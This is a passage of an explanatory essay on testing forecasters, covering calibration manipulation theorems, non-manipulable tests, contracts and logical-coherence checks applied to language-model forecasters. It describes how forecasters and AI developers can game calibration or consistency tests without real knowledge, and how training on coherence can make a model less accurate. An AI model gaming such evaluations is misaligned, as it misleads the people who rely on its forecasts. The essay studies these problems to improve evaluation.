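The forecaster may be a true expert, who knows the law behind the outcomes and reports it honestly. The tester has no theory of her own about, say, the weather, so she wants true experts to pass no matter what the law is.

A strategic forecaster, who doesn't know the law, needs to choose his forecasts at random. Suppose he instead follows a fixed rule to forecast either a 25% or a 75% chance of rain each day. For any such rule, there is a sequence of weather in which it rains every time he says 25% and stays dry every time he says 75%. If he chooses by tossing a coin each morning, no sequence of weather is certain to produce this mismatch, because the rain doesn't depend on his coin.

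### Staying calibrated in any weather

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way will be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes. Lecture slides by Pomatto give a version in which the forecaster can only give the chance of rain as 1/4 or 3/4. The calibration test is crude because there are only two possible forecasts. The forecaster passes if it rains after at most half of the 1/4 forecasts and at least half of the 3/4 forecasts.

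The forecaster keeps two running totals. The excess, *E*, is the number of rainy days on which he said 1/4, minus half the number of times he said it. The deficit, *D*, is half the number of times he said 3/4, minus the number of those days on which it rained. A positive total means that the forecast is failing the test. (The slides divide both totals by the number of days, which doesn't change the rule.) Each morning he does the following:

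- If *D* is zero or less, he says 3/4.
- If *D* is positive but *E* is zero or less, he says 1/4.
- If both are positive, he says 1/4 with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 3/4 otherwise.

Here are six days, with weather and coin tosses I made up.

| Day | *E* before | *D* before | Chance of saying 1/4 | Forecast | Weather | *E* after | *D* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | Dry | 0 | 0.5 |
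| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Dry | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Dry | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Dry | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster's record after six days is poor. He gave a 3/4 chance of rain twice, and it was dry both times. He gave a 1/4 chance four times, and it rained twice, which is barely good enough.

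In the long run he is safe, because his errors grow more slowly than his record. The proof looks at the sum of the squares, *E*² + *D*². On day 6, rain would have raised *E* by a half if he said 1/4, or lowered *D* by a half if he said 3/4. Since (*E* + ½)² is *E*² + *E* + ¼ and (*D* − ½)² is *D*² − *D* + ¼, the expected change in the sum is

2/3 × (0.5 + ¼) + 1/3 × (−1 + ¼) = ¼

He chose the odds so that the 0.5 and the −1 would cancel. They also cancel on a dry day, when both signs are reversed. Whatever the weather, therefore, the sum of squares of the positive totals grows by at most ¼ a day on average. After *n* days its expected value is at most *n*/4, so the totals are typically no larger than about half the square root of *n*. After 10,000 days that is 50, or 0.5% of the number of days.

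Foster and Vohra's full theorem allows any number of different forecasts, so the forecaster could use every whole percentage. None of this requires him to know anything about rain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys a related family of methods, first proposed by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, which also make predictions by correcting past mistakes. It shows that these methods can achieve many kinds of calibration.

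A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test without being a fraud. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that Foster and Vohra's result is good news for someone who simply wants to be calibrated. But it is a problem for a tester who wants to find out whether the forecaster knows something she doesn't, because she could have predicted before the test began that he would pass.

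A knowledgeable forecaster can also exploit the calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker and must stay calibrated to be believed. For example, suppose an umbrella shop publishes rain forecasts, and customers buy when the forecast is at least 50%. Over 100 days, the shop knows that the chance of rain is 90% on 40 days and 10% on the other 60. Honest forecasts would sell umbrellas on 40 days. But the shop could announce 50% on all 40 of the 90% days and on 40 of the 10% days. It should rain on 36 + 4 = 40 of those 80 days, so the 50% forecasts are calibrated, and the shop sells umbrellas on twice as many days.

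### Why a better test doesn't solve the problem

Sandroni proved in 2003 that using a stricter test than calibration does not solve this problem, at least for a very large class of tests. Suppose a test always ends after a finite number of outcomes, and a true expert passes it with probability at least 1 − *ε* under every possible law. Then for any *δ* above zero, there is a random strategy that requires no knowledge of the law and passes with probability at least 1 − *ε* − *δ* on every sequence of outcomes. For example, if true experts pass at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing can pass at least 94.9% of the time.

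That is the later, more general form of the theorem. According to *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), Sandroni's original version covered tests that have a common deadline and use only the forecasts made along the way. Later proofs also cover tests that use what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which rock-paper-scissors illustrates. If you know the probability that your opponent will choose each move, you can at least break even on average. The minimax theorem implies that you therefore have a single random strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. That strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

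The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the law, he could announce it and pass with probability 1 − *ε*, because the tester has promised that true experts will pass. If nature picked one of several laws by lottery, the lottery would amount to a law, and he could announce that. So he can pass with this probability whenever he knows how nature will play. By the minimax theorem, he must also have a random strategy that passes almost as often without that knowledge. The theorem needs the finite deadline to apply.

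This proof shows that a winning strategy exists but not how to find it. The problem is hard to fix because the proof starts from the tester's promise not to fail a true expert.

Even removing the deadline has limited benefit. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, for any test that keeps this promise, a strategic forecaster can choose a number of days in advance, even enough to last until he retires, and very probably avoid rejection for that long.

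### Beating a benchmark by a hair

The tester could instead ask the forecaster to beat a benchmark, but *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows that beating one can mean little. Suppose the benchmark gives a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days, and a probability of 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of weather. The forecaster passes if he gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did.

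The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 sequences at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Unless the weather follows the sequence he ruled out, he passes with a likelihood ratio of 1,024/1,023, or about 1.001. His chance of failing is 1 in 1,024 whatever the weather does. The trick also works against other benchmarks that give every sequence some probability.

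Suppose the forecaster rules out ten rainy days in a row. His first forecast is a 49.95% chance of rain. If the first day is dry, he has already beaten the benchmark and copies it from then on. If it rains, he lowers his forecast to 49.90% for the second day, and he keeps lowering it after each rainy day. After nine rainy days, he has to say that rain on the tenth is impossible. He is like a gambler who doubles his bet after every loss, who will almost certainly make a tiny profit but has a small chance of losing everything. In the test by betting, the tester's $1 would very probably grow to about $1.001.

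A tester can prevent this by requiring a large likelihood ratio. If she requires a ratio of 100, the forecaster passes on a sequence only if he gave it a probability of at least 100/1,024. His probabilities must add up to 1, so at most ten sequences can reach that threshold. However he randomizes, there is some sequence on which he has less than a 1% chance of passing.

But now a true expert can fail too. If the chance of rain really is 50% every day, the benchmark is right and an honest expert will have a likelihood ratio of 1. Sandroni's theorem assumes that a true expert will pass the test, so it doesn't apply here.

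### Ruling out some laws in advance

She can break it openly by announcing that she will consider only certain laws. In an example from Olszewski and Sandroni, she excludes every law whose daily forecasts stay too close to 50% on average. Given enough days, an expert who knows one of the remaining laws will very probably beat coin-flipping by whatever factor she demands, and no strategic forecaster can be sure of doing so.

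Pomatto calls the set of laws that the tester allows a paradigm, and works out when a paradigm makes testing possible. Some weighted average of the allowed laws must differ greatly from every one of them. If the average were allowed, a forecaster could announce it without knowing which law was true, and the tester would have to pass him in case he was right. The best test then compares the forecaster being tested with a fictitious one who starts from the average and learns from the weather. The real forecaster passes if his law gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the fictitious forecaster did. Pomatto proves that, for a given number of days and a given risk of failing true experts, no other kind of test is harder to manipulate.

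Suppose the chance of rain is either 80% every day or 20% every day, independently of the other days. The fictitious forecaster starts out undecided between the two, so she says 50% on the first day and, if it rains, 68% on the second. Over eleven days, an expert who correctly announces the 80% law beats her if it rains at least six times, which has a 98.8% chance of happening. A strategic forecaster has to guess which law to announce, so he can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing. With 100 very different laws, he would guess right about 1% of the time.

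This approach works only if the tester already knows a lot. For daily rain, she might be able to defend a list of plausible laws. It is hard to see who could draw up such a list for the effect of AI on medicine over thirty years. If her list omits the true law, she will reject the one forecaster who is right.

### Tests that may never give a verdict

Some tests reliably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are, yet give a forecaster who knows nothing no strategy for reliably passing. Dekel and Feinberg found the first such test in 2006. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover these tests because they may never reach a verdict.

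Tests without a deadline come in two main kinds. In a verification test, a forecaster who deserves to pass gets that verdict after finitely many outcomes. In a falsification test, one who deserves to fail gets that verdict after finitely many outcomes, but one who deserves to pass may wait forever. Pomatto's slides show that every verification test that true experts pass is manipulable, while some falsification tests are not. This gives some mathematical support to Popper's preference for refutation over confirmation.

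The slides prove it with swans. The tester asks the forecaster for a law about the colours of all future swans. She then finds a number *n* large enough that, under his law, the chance that the first *n* swans are white and a later one is black is less than 5%. She rejects him only if that happens. If he says that each swan independently has a 99% chance of being white, *n* is 299. If he says 50%, *n* is 5. A true expert has less than a 5% chance of being rejected, because the tester used his own law to choose *n*.

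A strategic forecaster who chooses at random between those two laws will fail with either one if 299 white swans arrive and then a black one. The same is true of any finite list of laws. If enough white swans arrive before a black one, he will fail with every law on the list, so no strategy passes the test on every sequence.

This test is nearly worthless in practice. If a black swan appears among the first five, the tester accepts both forecasters, and if every swan is white, she waits forever. Olszewski and Sandroni built a stronger version, in which some continuation of events will lead to the strategic forecaster's rejection, whatever has happened so far. They don't claim that he is likely to fail it or that a law that passes must be close to the truth, and they don't recommend the test. For any law that somebody names, he can arrange to pass on a set of sequences that has almost all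 the probability under that law, so his risk of rejection may be tiny.

These tests also require the forecaster to give a probability law for the whole future on the first day. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves that if the forecaster only has to state each day's probability as it comes, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass every test that true experts pass, except some that exist only as mathematical abstractions. Chatbots normally give one probability at a time. In principle, a tester could get a complete law from a frozen copy of a model by feeding it every possible history and recording its answers, but would have to invent the histories.

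### Testing one forecaster against another

Adding a second forecaster makes the tester's job much easier. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly says unemployment has a 40% chance of rising, and another says 30% for the same periods. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one forecaster will turn out to be wrong. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turn this into a test they call cross-calibration. The tester groups the periods by what both forecasters said, instead of checking each forecaster's record separately.

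A true expert always passes this test in the long run, whatever the other forecaster does. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a false expert tested beside a true one will fail under all but a small set of true laws. "Small" has a technical meaning here that doesn't necessarily imply a low probability. The result holds because a false expert can pass only if his forecasts stay close to the true expert's on all but finitely many days, and he can't reliably do that without knowing what the true expert knows.

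Al-Najjar and Weinstein also compare two forecasters, using the likelihood ratio. If one is informed, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. The limit can be set in advance, whereas cross-calibration may take much longer under some laws than others.

Both results require an informed forecaster to be present. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, show that the likelihood ratio is essentially the only way to rank two forecasters that meets a few reasonable conditions, but they stress that it doesn't measure whether either is right. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and both forecasters are wrong, one always saying 60% and the other always saying 10%. If it rains on five days out of ten, the likelihood ratio still favors the first by a factor of about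 135.

When every forecaster is ignorant, a stricter form of cross-calibration still fails all but one of them on most sequences, in the same technical sense of "most". But it also fails some true experts, and it assumes that the forecasters randomize separately. Feinberg and Stewart note that two false experts who share their coin tosses can act as one and both pass. This is a serious worry for AI, because two chatbots built on the same model may give similar answers without anyone planning it, and their agreement would hide their ignorance.

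Comparing decisions is harder than comparing forecasts. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers people whose choices affect the data, so announcing a test can change the evidence used in that test.

### Keeping the test secret or hard to beat

All the strategies so far require the forecaster to know the test. Choosing a test at random doesn't help the tester if he knows the probability of each test, because he can still find a strategy that passes nearly as often as a true expert. But if she can hide those probabilities too, he is no longer guaranteed to pass that often. Olszewski and Sandroni give a small example with two outcomes, in which the test must give true experts only a 3/8 chance of passing. The forecaster can pass almost 3/8 of the time if he can predict her test, but she can hold him to 2/8 if she can predict how he will randomize. Since each does better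 by predicting the other, the game has no stable solution.

Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that although an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any one test of day-by-day forecasts, he can't manipulate all of them at once. A tester therefore gains something by checking a property she never announced, such as how the forecaster did on Tuesdays or on questions about ports. If she publishes the method afterwards, though, she can surprise him only once.

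Limited computing power may protect her too. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test of day-by-day forecasts that can be manipulated in theory, but only with a very demanding computation. The tests people actually use offer little protection of this kind, since the calibration rule above needs only two running totals and a coin. A company that trains AI systems may also find it easy to manipulate a test that a person with a laptop could not.

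### Contracts that only an expert would sign

A tester who can't detect an ignorant forecaster might still be able to deter him. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a contract that pays a forecaster for his law but charges him a larger penalty if the law fails the test. Say the reward is $1,000, the penalty is $10,000, and true experts fail 5% of the time. A true expert expects to make $500, so he signs. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can keep his risk of failure near 5%, so he signs too. If the test can't be manipulated, then however he chooses his law, there is some sequence of outcomes on which he would almost certainly fail and lose $9,000. He will refuse if he is cautious enough to judge the contract by its worst case, but a less cautious ignorant forecaster may still sign.

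The contract appeals to the tester because she learns something when the forecaster signs or refuses, before any outcome is known. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, find that she can't separate experts from charlatans this way if they differ only in what they already believe. A charlatan would also find it worthwhile to sign any contract that every expert would sign, because whatever he believes, he expects the same payment as an expert with those beliefs.

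The result changes if being an expert means knowing where to look for more information. For this case, Whitmeyer and Zhang use a simple contract. The tester pays the forecaster a fee. The forecaster names an outcome that he says will not happen, and he pays a penalty if it does.

They give an example with two theories about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a medical trial succeeds. One theory gives success a 75% chance and the other 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Suppose the study costs $50, the fee is $375 and the penalty is $800 (the amounts are mine). A charlatan who thinks success and failure are equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose $25 on average, so he refuses. The expert runs the study and names the outcome that its result makes less likely. He pays the penalty if that outcome happens, which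 it does 3/8 of the time, so he pays $300 on average. After subtracting that and the $50 for the study from his fee, he makes an average of $25.

However, a charlatan who thinks one outcome has more than about a 53% chance would also sign, because he expects to make money. He might be completely wrong. The contract therefore deters charlatans who are unsure about the outcome, but not overconfident ones. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can screen out every charlatan if experts with every possible belief are willing to sign it.

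A chatbot has no money to lose, so its maker would have to sign the contract. The workshop owner could ask the company to name the outcome it considers less likely, duty or no duty, and promise to compensate her if that outcome occurs. A refusal would not prove much, since companies have other reasons to avoid such promises. The idea would not work for a prediction about 2056, because Olszewski and Sandroni's calculation assumes that a distant loss matters as much to the forecaster as an immediate one, and the people who signed would have moved on long before the payment was due.

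### AI systems tuned to a known test

These theorems are about ideal players and are not evidence that any AI company has cheated. But a developer who adjusts a system until it does well on a published test is in much the same position as the strategic forecaster, even if she is honest. If events to which the system gave 90% happened only 70% of the time, she can add a step that turns every 90% into 70%. This improves the system's calibration without giving it any more information about import duties.

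A tester can easily block some of these tricks. Foster and Vohra's rule works only if the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, so it fails if the tester collects a large batch of forecasts before any of the questions resolve. A forecaster who knows the overall frequency can still be calibrated without seeing those outcomes, but its forecasts are no more useful than those of the forecaster who gave every cardinal a 1% chance.

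Discrimination is much harder to fake than calibration. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether the chance of rain that day is 90% or 10%, and only one forecaster can see the coin. Another forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% every day, but his expected Brier score will be 0.25, while the one who sees the coin can expect 0.09. Randomizing forecasts or correcting past mistakes can't close that gap on average, because earlier weather gives no information about the next coin toss.

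The uninformed forecaster might do better if the days followed a pattern he could learn from past weather, but then he would know something. So tuning an AI system for a low Brier score on fresh questions is much less worrying than tuning it for calibration. If the system reliably beats a well-informed rival by a wide margin without influencing the outcomes, it must have information or judgment that the rival lacks. A company's claim that its system beat a benchmark in 999 contests out of 1,000 is much weaker evidence unless the company also says by how much.

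## What do contradictions between forecasts reveal before the outcome?

Suppose a chatbot gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and we can tell before the votes are counted, because only one candidate can win and the chances add up to 120%. A bettor could profit from the mistake. At a 60% chance, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins is 60 cents, so she could sell the chatbot one contract on each candidate and collect $1.20. She would pay out $1 if either candidate won and nothing if a third did, so she would make at least 20 cents.

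A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. It is possible only when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that together they break the laws of probability. Checking for incoherence requires neither a track record nor an outcome, so the workshop owner could do it before Friday.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that whenever a forecaster's probabilities violate the laws of probability, someone can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for a finite list of events: no Dutch book is possible if and only if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of the forecaster's probabilities.

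If such a distribution exists, every bet at the forecaster's prices makes an average profit of zero under it, so no bet can win in every outcome. Conversely, if no such distribution exists, some set of bets is certain to win. A tester who has searched a list of forecasts for every possible Dutch book has therefore checked everything the laws of probability require of that list.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each dollar she stakes:

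profit = the largest value, over all choices of stakes *b*, of the smallest value, over all outcomes *j*, of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake means selling a contract instead of buying it, and the sizes of the stakes can total at most $1. In the election, the bettor made 20 cents on two $1 contracts, or 0.10 per dollar.

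Their worked example concerns a share's return over one day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. In separate answers, a model gave a 0.4000 chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance for between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance for between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they total 0.7833. The bettor buys a contract on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range. Whatever the share does, the payouts cancel, and she keeps the difference of 0.0334. Spread over three contracts, that is about 0.011 per dollar.

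The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Adding 0.011 to each narrow range and subtracting it from the wide one removes the contradiction, and no smaller changes would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the bettor's guaranteed profit always equals this distance, using the minimax theorem, which Sandroni's result also relies on. If the bettor knew the right probabilities, she would stake her whole dollar on the event whose stated probability was furthest off, and her expected profit would equal that gap. Her worst case is the coherent set of probabilities that makes the largest gap as small as possible. The minimax theorem shows that she can guarantee herself a profit equal to that smallest gap without knowing which probabilities are right.

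The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against contradictory forecasts also gives a minimum for their error, because the correct probabilities can't contradict each other. For example, if a chatbot gives each of the two candidates in an election a 60% chance of winning, the probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by at least 10 percentage points, though the error could be much larger.

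### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on 15 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns without its name, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models answered a question about each event in a separate session, as if each question came from a different user. Across all variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

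The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per dollar. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent at 0.199, so on a typical stock and day at least one of its 14 probabilities was wrong by roughly 20 points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rankings by coherence and Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

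Coherence also separated the models more clearly than the Brier score did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in guaranteed profit by more than chance would explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score. Coherence is therefore an attractive test when few questions have resolved, provided that it is a good proxy for accuracy.

Leakage may explain part of the correlation. Several models were trained on data that runs past the end of 2025, so they could have memorized some of the returns they were supposed to predict. A model that had memorized a return would get an excellent Brier score and be perfectly coherent, which would strengthen the correlation without any forecasting skill. Hiding the stocks' names makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

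Andrews and Sarkar studied what makes a model contradict itself, using GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the test period. Random variation explains little, because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks had a large effect. Contradictions increased when the person asking mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. They increased most when the person expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and the worst remarks multiplied the guaranteed profit about tenfold. This could happen if the model moves every answer towards the number in the remark. If its answers would have been 30% for an event and 70% for its opposite, and each moves a quarter of the way towards 70%, they become 40% and 70%, which add up to 110%.

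Adding a news headline about the company also increased contradictions, even though a good forecaster would want to see it. The contradictions almost vanished when the model received all 14 questions at once and could make its numbers add up, which takes arithmetic but no knowledge of the stock. A tester who wants to find contradictions therefore has to ask the questions separately.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains why even a strong model can contradict itself. Suppose half of all writers say that a plywood duty is coming and half say it isn't, and the writers who expect it mostly use the language of the timber trade. A model trained to predict text may then give 70% when someone asks in trade language and 30% when someone asks in plain language. Each number correctly reflects how often writers in that style say the duty is coming. But both are forecasts of the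 same event, so a bettor who could trade at the model's prices would buy at 30 cents, sell at 70, and make 40 cents whether or not the duty came. Dragonevskiy proves that in this situation neither more data nor a larger model removes the contradiction, because training never compares the two answers.

### Ten kinds of contradiction

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr introduced this way of checking AI forecasters in 2023, proposing that testers check whether a model's answers are logically consistent when they can't check whether they are correct. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

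Two of them then asked whether such failures predict accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models of that year, all since superseded. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. They built groups of logically linked questions from these for ten kinds of consistency check.

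They scored violations in two ways. The arbitrage score is again a guaranteed profit, but against a market whose prices respond to each trade, and it penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation scores about 0.01. Giving 89% and 1% scores about 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100% and Andrews and Sarkar's measure would score them the same. The frequentist score measures how far the stated probabilities are from any that a forecaster would report after simulating the future many times and counting how often each event happens.

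The table shows the correlation between each check's arbitrage score and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means that forecasters with worse contradictions also tended to be less accurate. The middle column, which is not from the paper, shows whether someone who answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

| What the forecasts must satisfy | Does 50% always pass? | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
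|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same answer | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" is within the range that A and B allow | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within the range that A and B allow | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
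| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| **All checks together** | | **0.62** | **0.49** |

The simplest check, which catches a forecaster giving two rival candidates 60% each, is among the least dependable. On the news questions, forecasters that failed it more badly were slightly more accurate. The best predictors of accuracy were the checks on conditional probabilities, such as whether the chance of a duty, times the chance of a price rise if there is a duty, equals the chance of both. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the only three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. A forecaster can pass the others by being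 vague, which may be why they predict accuracy so poorly. The pattern is weaker on the other set of questions, and with so few forecasters every figure in the table is rough. Picking the 0.92 correlation after seeing all ten checks favors lucky results as well as good checks, though that check did hold up on the second set.

Better models may simply be better at everything, including arithmetic and forecasting, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, they correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam without forecasting questions, and got 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined arbitrage score correlates only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the combined frequentist score reaches 0.85 and 0.66.

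If general ability explains much of the correlation, contradictions should help a tester tell strong models from weak ones but not choose between two strong ones, which is probably the choice the workshop owner faces. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) found this pattern in a different task, where language models judged contests between other models. The judges' consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with their own standing on a public leaderboard. Among the strongest judges, the correlation was only 0.12, partly because there were so few of them.

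Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so anyone can already count a forecaster's contradictions. It is still a hypothesis that the more consistent forecasters will also be more accurate over several years, but anyone who has saved the forecasts can test it when the questions resolve.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008. A coherence test works at any horizon because it compares forecasts only with one another. For the same reason, these figures don't show whether the ten-year forecasts are as good as the two-year ones.

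### Coherent and wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong but not which one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event can't be more probable than the first. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both forecasts to 45%. If the correct probabilities were 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

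Predd and others showed in 2009 that even this blind repair, which moves incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set, is guaranteed to lower their total squared error whatever happens. Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial repairs. In the election example, the total falls by 0.105 (from 0.61 to 0.505) if the candidate wins by between one and five points, and by 0.005 otherwise. But the guarantee covers only the total, so a user who needs just one of the two answers could end up with a worse one.

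Larger contradictions matter more. The workshop owner might ask, in fresh sessions, how likely the duty is to come into force by 1 March and by 1 June. If the answers are 90% and 80%, at least one is off by five points or more, which would hardly change her decision about the plywood. If the chatbot gives a 90% chance that the duty will be in force on 1 March and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one answer is off by 25 points or more, and she should be reluctant to rely on either when buying a year's stock.

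We learn much less from finding no contradiction between forecasts than from finding one. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can make a Dutch book against him (a set of bets that guarantees him a loss), because his beliefs are consistent with each other. Dragonevskiy found something similar when testing a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, on facts instead of forecasts. Its answers were almost free of contradictions on his main measure, but it was close to certain about nearly everything, including statements about invented people and things.

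An incoherent forecaster can also be much more useful than a coherent one. Suppose the duty has an 85% chance. A source that gives 90% to the duty and 20% to no duty is incoherent, since its answers add up to 110%, but its expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better). A coherent source that gives 50% to each has an expected score of 0.25.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts that change over time. Suppose a minister will give a speech on Tuesday, and the chatbot gives a 50% chance that he will support the duty. In one fresh session, the workshop owner tells it that he did, and it puts the chance of the duty at 95%. In another, she tells it that he didn't, and it gives 65%. These average 80%, so its forecast of 90% today is inconsistent with how it would update after the speech. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate that a bettor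 could take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of such a forecaster's money, where *D* is the difference between today's forecast and that average. The limit here is about 9% of its money.

Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". In their experiments on statistical models that select which data to collect next, incoherence often changed the selection, but how much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

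### Training a forecaster to agree with itself

A forecaster who knows nothing can always pass a coherence test by picking any probability distribution and answering every question from it. He doesn't need to randomize his answers, as a strategic forecaster does to be calibrated. Consistency can therefore be useful evidence of accuracy only if forecasters became consistent by understanding the world, and the correlation between the two may disappear once developers aim at consistency itself.

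Some evidence suggests that learning to forecast also makes a model somewhat more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news stories. They rewarded it for correct and well-calibrated answers, but never for consistency. The model became more accurate and contradicted itself less on the questions that Paleka and colleagues had prepared for 2028.

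Contradictions are much more reliable evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts GPT-4o-mini with several linked questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. This made its forecasts more consistent on the kinds of checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other kinds of checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting any better.

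Dragonevskiy found a more dramatic failure when he trained a small model on facts. He rewarded it for correct answers and penalised it by the profit that an ideal bettor could make from its contradictions. The contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but two of the four runs failed badly. A model could avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers prevented this in eight of ten new runs. This is a single-author preprint about small models, but it gives an example of training that made answers more coherent and less accurate.

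The most direct evidence about forecasts comes from Yuan and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They took forecasts GPT-5.1 had made with web search on ForecastBench questions. For each question, another model wrote related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered each of these separately. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read all the answers in each group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts. The training gave roughly equal weight to a penalty for contradictions, a penalty for straying from the original forecasts, and the Brier score.

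On 1,587 test questions, the Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Other tests left out parts of the method or used simpler methods. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers forecasts that should add up to 100%, and "order" covers forecasts where a stricter version of an event can't be more probable than a looser one.

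| Method | Brier score | Contradictions in sums | Contradictions in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest repair that restores coherence | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

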